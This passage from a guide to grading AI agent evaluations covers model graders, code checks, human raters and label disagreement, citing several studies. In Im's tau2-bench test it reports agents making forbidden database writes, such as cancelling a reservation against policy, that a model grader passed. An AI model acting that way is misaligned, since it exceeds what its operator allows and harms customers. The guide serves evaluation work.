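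These faults had been there from the start, when the best agents scored around 20%, but a check can only reject good work if an agent produces some. Suppose a check wrongly fails one correct answer in ten and never passes a wrong one. If an agent answers 20 of 100 tasks correctly, the check records 82 failures, and nobody is likely to notice that 2 of them are correct answers. If an agent answers 90 correctly, 9 of the 19 recorded failures are correct answers, so anyone who reads the failures will soon find one. Capable agents also solve tasks in ways the developers had not planned for. Opus 4.5 often used a correct but slightly different technique, and the automatic grading marked it wrong.

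The developers conclude that evaluators should check the last unsolved tasks by hand. That is good advice, but rechecking failures alone can only raise a score, so an evaluator who wants an accurate pass rate also has to read some of the passes.

### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

METR's August 2025 comparison of tests with human review shows why work that passes tests still needs human review. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests written by the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, on 38% of attempts. METR staff then reviewed 15 patches by hand and found none fit to merge as it stood. Only 4 of the 15 had passed the tests, so there is little direct evidence here of tests passing unfit work. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a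 patch that had passed, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for the maintainers to do the original tasks from scratch.

In METR's later, larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without being told where each patch came from. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted and approved only 68% of them, which suggests how much maintainers' decisions vary. METR scaled the models' results so that 68% counted as 100%. Even then, the maintainers' approval rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and they would have rejected about half of the patches that passed.

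Some of the rejections concerned style, but others were for patches that did not fix the issue or broke other code. Better tests could in principle catch those failures. METR does not take the gap as proof of a limit on what the models can do, because each model had one attempt and, unlike a human contributor, had no chance to respond to feedback.

In the same METR study, maintainers looked at 31 patches that the tests had rejected, covering 27 issues, and found valid work on only one issue. This offers some reassurance about wrong fails, though the patches were a small, non-random selection. OpenAI's 59.4% is not directly comparable, because OpenAI chose problems that a model kept failing and counted tests that could reject a correct patch, whether or not they had done so.

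As of late November 2026, METR's list of shorter research updates, *Notes*, included no newer review by maintainers. The most recent model in the March study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap for current models is unknown. Others have tried to close the gap by improving the graders. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition in which maintainers of 36 projects turned their own standards for merging into grading criteria. Code runs the tests and style checks and measures how much of the project a patch touches. It also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. A language model judges readability and design. Cognition reports 81% fewer wrong passes than on SWE-Bench Pro, but this is a developer's figure for its own product.

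### One set of episodes, scored four ways

Code can also catch errors that a model grader misses. Im ran 2,160 tau2-bench episodes, each a complete conversation between an agent and a simulated customer, and scored every one in four ways. The benchmark's own scoring compared the final database and the required actions with stored answers. GPT-4.1 mini graded each transcript twice, once without the airline's or shop's policy and once with it. The fourth grader was a simple coded rule that checked whether the task called for a change to the database (a "write") and whether one took place, and passed the episode if the two matched.

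The model grader gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of episodes but agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%. In nearly all the disagreements, the model grader passed an episode that the benchmark failed. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed.

To find out which was right, Im and a colleague labeled 120 episodes without seeing any grader's verdict. They confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden write in 11 of them. In one, a customer asked the agent to cancel a reservation, and the agent did so although the policy did not allow it. The conversation ended politely, and the model grader passed the episode. The model grader had been given shortened transcripts, so Im repeated the test on these 120 episodes with the full text and with stronger models.

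| Grader | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) | Agreement with people on whether the task was done correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 | 81.8% |
| Two-input rule | 0 | 2 | 76.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 | 58.0% |

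The policy made almost no difference to the smaller model, but it made GPT-5.6 Sol so strict that it marked most of the correct episodes as failures. The benchmark's scoring came closest to the human labels, but it marked as failures 9 of the 55 episodes in which the agent did everything right, which is the usual weakness of comparing against one stored answer.

The rule did well on forbidden writes largely because it was given the benchmark's information about which tasks call for no write, while the model graders had to work this out. The rule also doesn't check what a write contains. The two raters found 53 episodes in which the agent made the wrong decision about changing data, and the rule caught 24 of them. Most of those it missed involved a write that the task called for but that had the wrong content or came at the wrong time. One of the raters was Im and the other worked at the same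 organization, so the labels are less independent than they could be.

Model graders can also err toward failing good work. In *PROBE* (2026), a study of policy compliance by agents that use tools, a model grader reported violations in 77% of 207 cases, while people found them in 20%. During training of the study's auditing model, the number of turns that the grader flagged for changing data without the user's confirmation rose from 133 to 302. A coded check confirmed none of them. In both studies, code was the safer way to check whether a particular change took place.

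### What code can decide, and what needs a reader

Code can decide a criterion if the evidence is in a record or a program's behavior and the evaluator can say in advance which results are acceptable. A criterion that depends on what a passage means needs a reader, either a person or a model grader. Several of the refund criteria need both code and a reader.

| Refund criterion | Suitable grader |
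|---|---|
| The reply grants or refuses the refund correctly under the 30-day rule. | Code works out the right decision from the dates; a reader identifies the decision in the reply, unless the agent also records it in a fixed field. |
| Every remedy offered is in the policy. | A reader, since an offer can take any wording. Code can check any credit that the agent actually issued. |
| A refusal gives the 30-day limit as the reason. | A reader, since the number 30 may appear for some other purpose. |
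| A refusal expresses regret about the refusal itself. | A reader. |
| The order record matches the reply. | Code reads the record, and a reader the reply. |

Before relying on a code check, an evaluator can test it as Lu and colleagues describe. The task's author writes a valid solution that differs from the expected one, and if the check rejects it, the check is too rigid. This test would have exposed `get_annotation`. As with a rubric, the author also needs a solution that should fail, which would catch a state check that passes an agent that did nothing.

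When code can check either the outcome or the steps that led to it, checking the outcome is usually safer. An agent can reach the same correct refund in many ways, and an evaluator who grades the steps has to foresee all of them. A step that is itself required still needs its own check. For example, an agent that refunds the right amount without verifying the customer's identity can leave the same refund record as one that verified it, so the code has to look for the verification call in the log. It usually doesn't need to check the order of the other calls.

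## From prompt to recorded verdict in a model grader

A person or a model has to read the agent's reply to check the refund criterion "every remedy that the agent offers is in the policy", because an offer can be worded in any way. If a model grader does this, the evaluator's software inserts the evidence into a prompt, sends it to the model, extracts the verdict from the response and stores it. The verdict can change or be lost at any of these steps.

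### A prompt for one refund criterion

```
Decide whether a support agent's reply meets one criterion.
Ignore tone, length and every other quality.

CRITERION
Every remedy that the agent offers is in the refund policy.

VERDICTS
pass: the policy lists every remedy the reply offers, or the reply offers none.
fail: the reply offers at least one remedy that the policy does not list.
cannot_tell: part of the evidence is missing or cut off, and the
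missing part could change the verdict.

In the boundary cases, "I can offer you store credit" counts as an offer, but "I can ask a manager whether anything else is possible" does not, because it promises nothing.

EVIDENCE
Policy on remedies: {policy}
Conversation so far: {conversation}
Reply to judge: {reply}

First write the explanation. Quote each remedy offered and the policy
line that allows it, or state that no line does. Then give the verdict.
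```

The software sends the prompt with a schema that fixes the form of the response. The schema below specifies JSON, a text format made of named fields.

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "explanation": {"type": "string"},
    "verdict": {"enum": ["pass", "fail", "cannot_tell"]}
  },
  "required": ["explanation", "verdict"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The explanation for the day-45 reply should quote the offer of store credit and state that no policy line allows it, and the verdict should be "fail".

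The grader needs the conversation as well as the reply. If the customer asks for store credit and the agent answers "Yes, I can do that", the reply alone doesn't show what the agent offered. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) describes a setup in which graders scored each answer in MT-Bench's two-turn conversations without the earlier turn, so they had to assess responses to requests such as "revise your previous answer" without seeing the previous answer.

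Extra material can also make verdicts less accurate. In Im's airline test, adding the full policy led GPT-5.6 Sol to mark most of the correct episodes as fails. The refund prompt therefore includes only the part of the policy on remedies and omits the order record, which code checks.

### One criterion or several in each call

Anthropic recommends a separate model grader for each dimension of a task, and Huynh and colleagues' experiments support this, most strongly for yes/no questions. One reason is the halo effect, long known in human raters, in which a good impression of one quality raises the scores for others. A grader that has just given a reply's apology a high score may be more lenient about the store credit.

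In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch ran three language models on 5,003 pairs of an output and a criterion, using either one call per criterion or one call for all of an output's criteria. Separate calls cost more, but the cost rose by much less than the number of calls. Both methods gave the same answer to the paper's main question, which was whether cheaper specialized models could replace the language models. This suggests that the choice of method matters less for some rubrics than Huynh and colleagues' results imply, though it doesn't show that the two methods are equally accurate.

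Closely related questions can sometimes share a call. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) used a model grader to label how chatbots respond when a user disputes their answer. Each type of label had its own call, except that one call covered both the chatbot's social strategy and whether it apologized. The grader matched a human expert on 97.2% of the apology labels, so sharing a call did no obvious damage.

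### Reference answers and the statute study

The remedies criterion needs no reference answer, because the policy already sets the standard. For a question with a known answer, a grader without a reference must rely on its own knowledge and may score too generously. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models score pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without references. Two of the strongest graders gave even the rejected answers average scores between 7 and 8 out of 10. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most answers look strong in isolation, although they did not repeat the test with references.

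A reference answer can also shift a grader's verdicts in the opposite direction. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) collected questions about South Korean fire-safety law with official answers from the National Fire Agency. GPT-4o answered the questions and graded its own answers against the official ones. Two of the researchers then judged the answers independently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88.

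| Share of all answers | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader: correct** | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| **Grader: incorrect** | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The grader wrongly failed 10.8% of all answers and wrongly passed 0.9%. Its sensitivity was 61.2 ÷ 72.0, or 85%, and its specificity was 27.1 ÷ 28.0, or about 97%. It would therefore report a pass rate of 62.1% where people found 72.0%, even though it was grading answers from the same model.

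Chae and colleagues say that the grader may wrongly reject an answer that is factually consistent but underspecified. In their review of individual cases, however, they report that most wrong fails occurred when the official answer was short and the model's answer was more detailed. In one case, someone asked whether any part of a vehicle ramp open to the outside air could do without fire detectors. The official answer was that the ramp might count as a place with outside airflow, and that the person should consult the fire station. The model listed eight kinds of exempt place, including places with outside airflow. The human rater accepted the list, but the grader rejected it.

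Both kinds of error fit the wording of the prompt, which asked whether the answer was "factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer". It did not define "sufficiently", so a grader could penalize any difference from the official answer. It also asked for a single character, 1 or 0, with no explanation, so the verdicts themselves gave no clue to what had gone wrong. An instruction that settles these cases has to separate what an answer must contain from what it may contain:

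```
REQUIRED POINTS: {points}
REGULATION: {regulation}
pass: the answer states every required point, in any wording, and
contradicts neither the required points nor the regulation.
fail: the answer omits or contradicts a required point, or
contradicts the regulation.
Do not fail an answer for omitting other details of the official
answer, or for adding details that the regulation does not contradict.
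```

An expert writes the required points from the official answer before seeing any model answers. For the ramp, the expert has to decide whether "consult the fire station" is required. The list passes if it isn't and naming places with outside airflow is enough. The list fails if the answer must say that the ramp is such a place. Writing the required points first could also prevent some wrong passes. One official answer told a military unit to ask the Ministry of National Defense for a building's approval date, but the grader accepted a model answer that said to ask the fire authorities. The model answer fails if the ministry is a required point.

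Chae and colleagues did not test an instruction like this, so an evaluator should try it on answers with human labels and check for new wrong passes. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three model graders with experts on 100 samples and found a similar problem. The graders agreed with 89–98% of the rubric violations the experts found, but they were stricter than the experts about which items an output satisfied. The study's likely explanation is that the graders interpreted partial fulfillment differently. Zhu's grader made the opposite error and accepted points that were absent, so an evaluator can't assume that model graders are strict.

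### When the grader should answer "cannot tell"

A grader that can only return pass or fail has to guess when it lacks the policy text. Anthropic recommends letting it return "Unknown" when it doesn't have enough information. The refund prompt is narrower and allows "cannot tell" only when missing evidence could change the verdict. A reply that offers no remedy therefore passes even if the policy is missing, and a difficult case with complete evidence still needs a pass or a fail.

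Models don't always use such an option correctly. Chae and colleagues gave five models multiple-choice legal questions with a necessary document removed, and told them to choose "cannot be determined" if the evidence was insufficient. The models chose it on 43–72% of these questions. GPT-4o did best, but it also declined to answer 13.4% of questions when it had all the documents. These were older models answering questions rather than grading, but a grader that failed to use the option when evidence was missing would produce verdicts with no basis. An evaluator can test for this by deleting the policy from a few prompts. Code can also stop the call when the policy field is empty.

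The evaluator must then decide how "cannot tell" affects the score. *Autorubric*, the grading software by Rao and Callison-Burch, has four settings for this, called SKIP, ZERO, PARTIAL and FAIL. Suppose a reply meets four of the five equally weighted refund criteria, and the grader can't judge the fifth. Leaving out the fifth criterion gives a score of 4 out of 4, while counting it as zero gives 4 out of 5. The eval's report should state the setting and the number of "cannot tell" verdicts.

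### Explanation before verdict

A language model generates its response from left to right, so an explanation can affect the verdict only if it comes before the verdict. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) compared the two orders with 30 models. Putting the verdict first gave slightly worse results on average, especially with smaller models.

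Other evidence suggests that a grader can work without writing any explanation. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the language models with Perplexity's Decider and a similar model called Jev, neither of which writes text. Each was significantly less accurate than the language models in at most 6 of 27 comparisons, and the language models cost at least 16 times as much. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of explanations.

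A stronger reason to ask for an explanation is that a person can check it. The refund prompt asks for quotations because it's easy to see whether the reply and the policy contain them. Even so, an explanation may not match its verdict. Biskupski and Kleber judged up to 98% of GPT-4o's explanations to be of high quality, but only 80–86% of those from the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B, whose explanations often did not match its verdicts.

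Biskupski and Kleber also had each model review its own explanation and verdict in a second call. Nearly every combination of model and prompt did worse, although GPT-4o dropped by only 0.01 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1.

### Yes/no or a scale

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 12 graduate students and six language models to score the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on three scales. They compared the students' average score for each item with the models' average, using the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the two sets of scores are identical.

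| Benchmark | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | **0.853** | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| STS-B (similarity of sentences) | 0.905 | 0.878 | **0.928** |
| ToxiGen (toxic language) | **0.862** | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice (moral judgments) | **0.891** | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| SummEval (summaries) | **0.582** | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA (common false beliefs) | **0.565** | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench (open-ended questions) | 0.517 | **0.570** | 0.470 |

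The 0–5 scale gave the highest agreement overall and on four of the six benchmarks. But agreement depended more on the material than on the scale, ranging from 0.517 to 0.905 on the 0–5 scale alone. Raters could use fractions such as 3.5 on every scale, so the study varied the range of numbers rather than the number of possible answers. It did not include a yes/no option. Scores also did not convert reliably between scales. On MT-Bench, the agreement between a model's own scores on the three scales averaged only 0.740.

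Studies that compare different numbers of labels give more direct evidence for yes/no verdicts. In Alnasser and colleagues' study, the grader recorded whether a chatbot had maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its claim after a user objected. Where two human experts agreed on the label, the grader matched them in 44.9% of cases. After the researchers merged the four labels into two, "kept" and "dropped", the grader matched the experts in 85.2%.

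Part of that rise is arithmetic, because merging labels can remove a mismatch but never create one. The sample was also small, since the experts agreed on a four-way label for only 69 responses. The 85.2% probably covers more responses, because merging resolves some of the experts' disagreements. Chance matches become more common with fewer labels, so Cohen's kappa, which corrects for them, is a better guide. Over 320 responses, the grader's kappa with one expert rose from 0.52 to 0.67 after merging. The kappa between the two experts, on 100 of those responses, rose from 0.54 to 0.67, so people also found the finer distinctions difficult. Alnasser and colleagues merged the labels after grading and did not test a prompt that offered only two.

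*ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI research tools, provides similar evidence. Three model graders had macro F1 scores of 0.72–0.76 against human labels when they could answer only yes or no, and 0.53–0.57 when they could also give partial credit. Macro F1 averages accuracy over the labels. Random guessing among equally common labels would score about 0.50 with two labels and 0.33 with three, so much of the gap would arise even if the graders were no better at yes-or-no grading.

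For a pass/fail eval, the simplest approach is to ask the grader for the verdict directly. A score of 3 out of 5 still needs a cutoff, and people and models may interpret the scale differently. If the evaluator needs more detail, separate yes/no criteria can supply it. For example, Alnasser and colleagues' labels could become "the chatbot kept its main claim" and "the chatbot softened its claim".

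If the provider gives access to the model's probabilities, the evaluator can also record how likely the model was to answer "yes". Girrbach and colleagues found that using this probability to pick the better of two answers was at least as accurate as using a score out of 10. But the probability was usually close to 0 or 1, so it was poor at measuring degrees of quality.

### Single outputs or pairs

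Another option is to show the grader two replies and ask which is better. This helps detect small differences that single scores often miss. On a 1–5 scale, the Llama 70B grader in Girrbach and colleagues' study gave both answers the same score in 42.5% of pairs. A 1–10 scale reduced ties to 27.1%, but the share of pairs in which the grader scored the wrong answer higher, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 7.4% to 11.7%.

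In a pass/fail eval, two replies that both follow the policy should both pass, so ties are not a problem. Comparing two replies can't show whether the better one is good enough, and the result may depend on which reply comes first. Comparisons are more useful for choosing between two versions of an agent.

### When the software cannot read a verdict

Ayyagari ran a pilot in which two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, compared pairs of answers and wrote their verdicts as ordinary text. The software couldn't find a verdict in about 24% of Gemini's responses, but it found one in almost all of Claude's. Ayyagari had given Gemini the smallest possible allowance for reasoning. Some of Gemini's responses repeated the same text until they reached the limit of 4,096 tokens (the units of text that a model generates), so they ended before the verdict, which was due at the end.

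Ayyagari then required a schema with an explanation followed by a verdict, and the failures almost disappeared. In the main study, at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every grader and benchmark. It isn't clear why the schema worked so well, since text can also repeat endlessly inside a JSON field. Ayyagari notes that a required format can change how a model reasons, so an evaluator should recheck a grader against human labels after adding a schema.

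Asking for a format in the prompt is less reliable than enforcing it. Biskupski and Kleber tested four formats on 37 models. Most could include valid JSON somewhere in a response, but few consistently returned only JSON. Later, some models returned the label "somewhat_similar" when the only options were "similar" and "not_similar". An enforced list of verdicts prevents this, but it also hides the model's difficulty in choosing between them, so the prompt must define the boundary between verdicts.

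An unreadable response, or parse failure, contains no information about whether the output is good. Let *m* be the share of outputs without a readable verdict and *p* the pass rate among the rest. If the software counts every parse failure as "fail", the reported pass rate is

(1 − *m*) × *p*

With *p* = 80% and *m* = 24%, the reported rate is 60.8%. A second grader that gave the same readable verdicts with no parse failures would report 80%, and the agent would appear to have improved by 19 points.

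Leaving out the unread outputs gives 80%, which is right only if the failures to read them are unrelated to quality, and they may not be. With one of Biskupski and Kleber's prompts, models of up to 32 billion parameters returned a valid format for only 74–85% of outputs from attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules. Some models also refused to judge harmful text. An eval that drops these cases loses many of the outputs it was designed to catch. The pass rate over all outputs lies between (1 − *m*)*p*, if all the unread outputs deserve to fail, and (1 − *m*)*p* + *m*, if they all deserve to pass. In the example, that range is 60.8% to 84.8%.

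After a parse failure, it is best to send the same prompt again, up to a limit set in advance. The software can repair a missing bracket, but it should not guess which verdict an invented label meant. Retries don't always work; one item in Ayyagari's pilot failed in all ten runs. After the last attempt, the software should record "no verdict" and pass the output to a person. If nobody can review it, the eval's report should give the number of missing verdicts and the range above. Comparisons between two graders should use only outputs that both of them judged, as Rao and Callison-Burch did.

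A high failure rate is a reason to stop and fix the grader. Ayyagari's main study was set to abort if more than 1% of the responses in a run were unreadable. The range is always *m* wide, so that limit keeps the uncertainty to at most one percentage point.

### The stored record

| What to store | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, including the evidence | Shows whether the grader had the policy and the whole conversation |
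| The rubric version and the schema | Separates changes in the criteria from changes in the agent |
| The model version and settings, including reasoning effort and token limit | Allows someone else to repeat the judgment |
| The raw response from every attempt | Shows why a parse failure happened, and allows a corrected parser to read the response again |
| The explanation and the verdict | Allows a person to check the reasons |
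| The status: verdict, "cannot tell" or "no verdict" | Keeps missing evidence and software faults out of the count of failures |

The record should give the actual value of each setting, because "default" can mean different things. Rao and Callison-Burch left reasoning effort at its default, which was high on DeepSeek's own service but undocumented on OpenRouter, where they ran the model. Even a complete record doesn't guarantee that anyone can repeat the judgment. Ayyagari planned to use an older Gemini model, but the provider withdrew it during the study. Once a grader is unavailable, the stored responses are the only way to check its verdicts.

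## Human raters and the labels a grader is tested against

Counting a grader's errors assumes the reference labels are correct, but those labels depend on who assigned them and how.

### How people make a reference label

The evaluator starts by choosing the raters. Someone who knows the shop's policy will notice an unauthorized offer that an outsider would miss, so choosing experts removes errors that come from ignorance. But experts can share a blind spot. Two support managers may both pass a curt reply that most customers would find rude, and because they agree, comparing their labels won't reveal the problem.

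The raters then train by grading the same few replies, comparing their verdicts and discussing the differences until they apply each criterion the same way. This removes misreadings of the rubric, but it can hide that the rubric is unclear. If the raters settle a borderline case in conversation, they will grade consistently, but a model grader that has only the written rubric may not. Any such ruling therefore belongs in the rubric. The training examples should stay out of the test set, because the raters already know the agreed answers.

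After training, each rater judges alone, so that a confident rater can't sway the others. In SummEval, a collection of scored news summaries, three experts scored the summaries in two rounds, and in the second they could see one another's first scores. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) notes that their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Five crowdworkers scored the same summaries in one anonymous round and reached 0.49, so the experts agreed more than the crowdworkers only after seeing one another's scores. Some of the rise may come from experts correcting slips and some from deference to colleagues, but the scores don't show how much each contributed. Judging alone also means that raters can't point out facts that others have missed.

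Raters should also be blind to who or what produced an output, so that they can't favor or punish it for being written by AI. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) had reviewers grade 45 solutions to German law exam questions without telling them which came from people, from people using AI, or from AI alone. They also excluded reviews by each question's creator from their agreement figures, because the creator knows the intended solution. But blinding can also remove evidence that raters need. For example, stripping out formatting to conceal which agent wrote a reply would make it impossible to judge a criterion about formatting.

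Next, the evaluator compares the raters' labels and saves the original labels. The evaluator has to measure agreement between raters at this stage, because any later discussion is meant to bring them into agreement. The comparison reveals outputs that the raters labeled differently, but not outputs that they all labeled wrong.

Finally, the evaluator combines the raters' labels into one. With three raters, a majority vote corrects one person's mistake, but it can also overrule the only rater who noticed the store credit. With two raters, every disagreement is a tie, so a third person usually reads the output and both raters' reasons, then decides. That person can check the policy instead of counting votes, but may also impose a personal preference. With either method, the final label doesn't show whether the raters agreed.

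### An adjudicated label in practice

Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 conversations to Japanese health care. The conversations came from HealthBench, the set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria. They first tried the work on a few illustrative cases, which helped them write guidelines for the physicians, and left those cases out of the benchmark. For each conversation, two physicians who had not prepared its criteria judged separately whether a chatbot's answer met each criterion, and a group centered on physician co-authors settled the disagreements.

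The two physicians agreed on 75.6% of the 911 judgments where both had read the same wording (Cohen's kappa 0.51). The adjudicators therefore decided about a quarter of these labels.

The final labels were closer to one physician's verdicts than to the other's. Hisada and colleagues report a balanced F1, which gives "met" and "not met" equal weight and is 1 for a perfect match, of 0.858 for the physician recorded as A and 0.898 for the one recorded as B. Because the labels split almost evenly between "met" and "not met", these scores are close to simple agreement rates, which suggests that the adjudicators sided with B in nearly six disputes out of ten. Eight reviewers filled the two positions, so the gap does not mean that one person's views prevailed. Because a yes/no dispute has no midpoint, the final label keeps one physician's verdict and does not show that the other disagreed.

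The final labels also make model graders look better than physicians. Nine grader setups scored between 0.795 and 0.851 against the labels, while the two physicians scored 0.756 against each other. When scored against the final labels, both physicians did better than every grader, but this comparison favors the physicians because the verdicts they agreed on became the labels. A fairer test would compare the graders with physicians who had no part in making the labels.

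The physicians also proposed changes to the criteria in the same session in which they applied them, so they were not an outside panel working from a finished rubric. Recruiting such a panel would have added to the roughly 80 hours of physicians' time, or one hour per case, already budgeted for preparing and reviewing the cases.

### Where physicians disagreed on HealthBench

HealthBench has many more labels, which Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) used in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* to study why physicians disagree. They analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each consisting of one answer judged against one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

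Borgohain and Mariathas first divided the variation in the labels, "met" or "not met", among its possible sources.

| Source | Share of variation in labels | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are stricter than others on everything |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Some criteria are harder to meet than others |
| Residual | 81.8% | The particular answer, how each physician read it, and chance |

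Differences between individual physicians explain little of the disagreement. Seven physicians were unusually strict or lenient, but removing their votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Dismissing a few harsh raters will therefore not fix this kind of disagreement.

The 81.8% residual combines disagreement between physicians with real differences in quality between answers, because the statistical model had no separate term for the answer. A rough calculation separates the two. For yes/no labels, the variance among raters judging the same case is half the rate at which two of them disagree, or about 0.11 here, and the total variance is 0.18. Around 60% of the total variation therefore comes from physicians differing over the same answer for reasons other than general strictness, and a little over 20% comes from differences between answers.

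The criterion used in a case explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, depending on the method, which is even less than it explained of the variation in the labels. HealthBench has only 34 of these criteria, and the disagreement rate for each of the seven groups they fall into was between 19% and 30%. The data contain few very clear or very vague criteria, so they can't show how much a large change in clarity would affect disagreement. The result is therefore compatible with the evidence that rewriting a vague criterion can help.

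Disagreement was highest on borderline answers. It was 38.5% among the answers with the lowest pass rates (below one half) and 1.9% among those that nearly every physician passed. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because the pass rate and the disagreement are calculated from the same labels. If two physicians split on a case, its pass rate is exactly one half. When Borgohain and Mariathas estimated each case's quality without using its own labels, the relationship was weaker but still clear.

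Models had little success predicting disputes from the text. One that used simple features such as length scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and those that used a numerical representation of the full text did no better than chance. An evaluator therefore can't count on such models to pick out the cases that need a second rater.

The most useful result for someone repairing an eval is about uncertainty in the prompts. Physicians had separately tagged 711 of the prompts as containing either uncertainty that more information could remove, such as missing context or ambiguous wording, or only genuine medical uncertainty.

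| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement between physicians by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect (odds ratio 1.01). A plausible explanation is that physicians who know the evidence is unsettled can agree that a good answer should mention this. If a prompt leaves out the patient's age or medication, each physician may assume something different.

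This suggests that evaluators should look for missing facts before they blame disagreement on the difficulty of the subject. Borgohain and Mariathas caution that the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but the possible gain is larger than that figure suggests. If supplying the missing information brought the 28.0% down to 13.2%, disagreement across all the tagged cases would fall from about 19% to 13%. This estimate is optimistic because nobody has added the information and measured the result, and prompts that lack context may differ from the rest in other ways.

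Some prompts probably leave information out on purpose. The group of HealthBench criteria that tests whether a model asks for missing context had the highest disagreement rate, at 30.0%. Supplying the context would defeat the purpose of those tests, so the criterion has to be more specific instead. In the refund case, if the agent can't see the purchase date, "the reply asks for the purchase date before deciding" is easier to judge than "the reply seeks relevant context".

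### When more than one verdict is reasonable

Sometimes a single rater finds both verdicts reasonable. Under one refund criterion, a reply that refuses a refund must express regret. If the reply is "Unfortunately, I can't refund this order," a careful reader could count "unfortunately" as regret or dismiss it as a figure of speech. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study such cases in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They contrast forced choice, in which a rater must pick one answer, with a response set, in which the rater marks every answer that could reasonably apply.

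Suppose that three groups of 100 people judge the reply above.

| | Lenient group | Cautious group | Decided group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "pass" is reasonable | 40 | 40 | 64 |
| Only "fail" is reasonable | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| Both are reasonable | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **Forced choice: pass / fail** | 64 / 36 | 46 / 54 | 64 / 36 |
| **Response sets: include pass / include fail** | 70 / 60 | 70 / 60 | 64 / 36 |

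The lenient and cautious groups hold the same views, and their response sets are identical. Under forced choice, 24 of the 30 undecided people in the lenient group pass the reply, compared with 6 of the 30 in the cautious group. A majority vote therefore labels the reply a pass in the lenient group (40 + 24 = 64) and a fail in the cautious group (40 + 6 = 46).

Suppose the lenient group is the human panel and the other two columns are model graders, each run 100 times on the reply. An evaluator who compares forced choices will prefer the decided grader, because its 64 to 36 split matches the panel's exactly. But the decided grader never labels both verdicts reasonable, while the cautious grader's underlying judgments match the panel's. Guerdan and colleagues prove that no analysis of the forced choices alone can correct this error. Unless raters have instructions for cases where both answers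 are reasonable, infinitely many combinations of underlying views fit the same forced-choice labels.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how the method of choosing a grader affects its performance on two jobs: deciding which outputs to block, and estimating how common a property such as toxicity is. In the final version of the study, which covers 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, they report that graders chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets.

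The 31% is a worst case, and it depends on assumptions about raters. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate how often someone who picked one answer would also have accepted the other. When they assumed this was rare, the best forced-choice measures, which compare the full distribution of labels instead of only the majority label, did almost as well as response sets.

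The simplest remedy is to tell raters what to do in such cases. The shop can rule that "unfortunately" is enough, or it can add a third option for replies on which both verdicts are reasonable. That option needs its own name, because "cannot tell" is already used for missing evidence. If the shop can do neither, it can collect response sets, although these take raters more effort and may cost more. An evaluator who already has forced-choice labels can collect both forced-choice ratings and response sets on a small sample, then use that sample to correct the remaining labels. In the experiments, 100 such items worked nearly as well as full response sets.

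With response sets, whoever uses the results must still decide whether to pass an output that is acceptable on one reading but not on another. A website that filters toxic comments may want to block any comment that is toxic on either reading, while the shop may pass a reply that only some readers would find cold.

### Naming the humans

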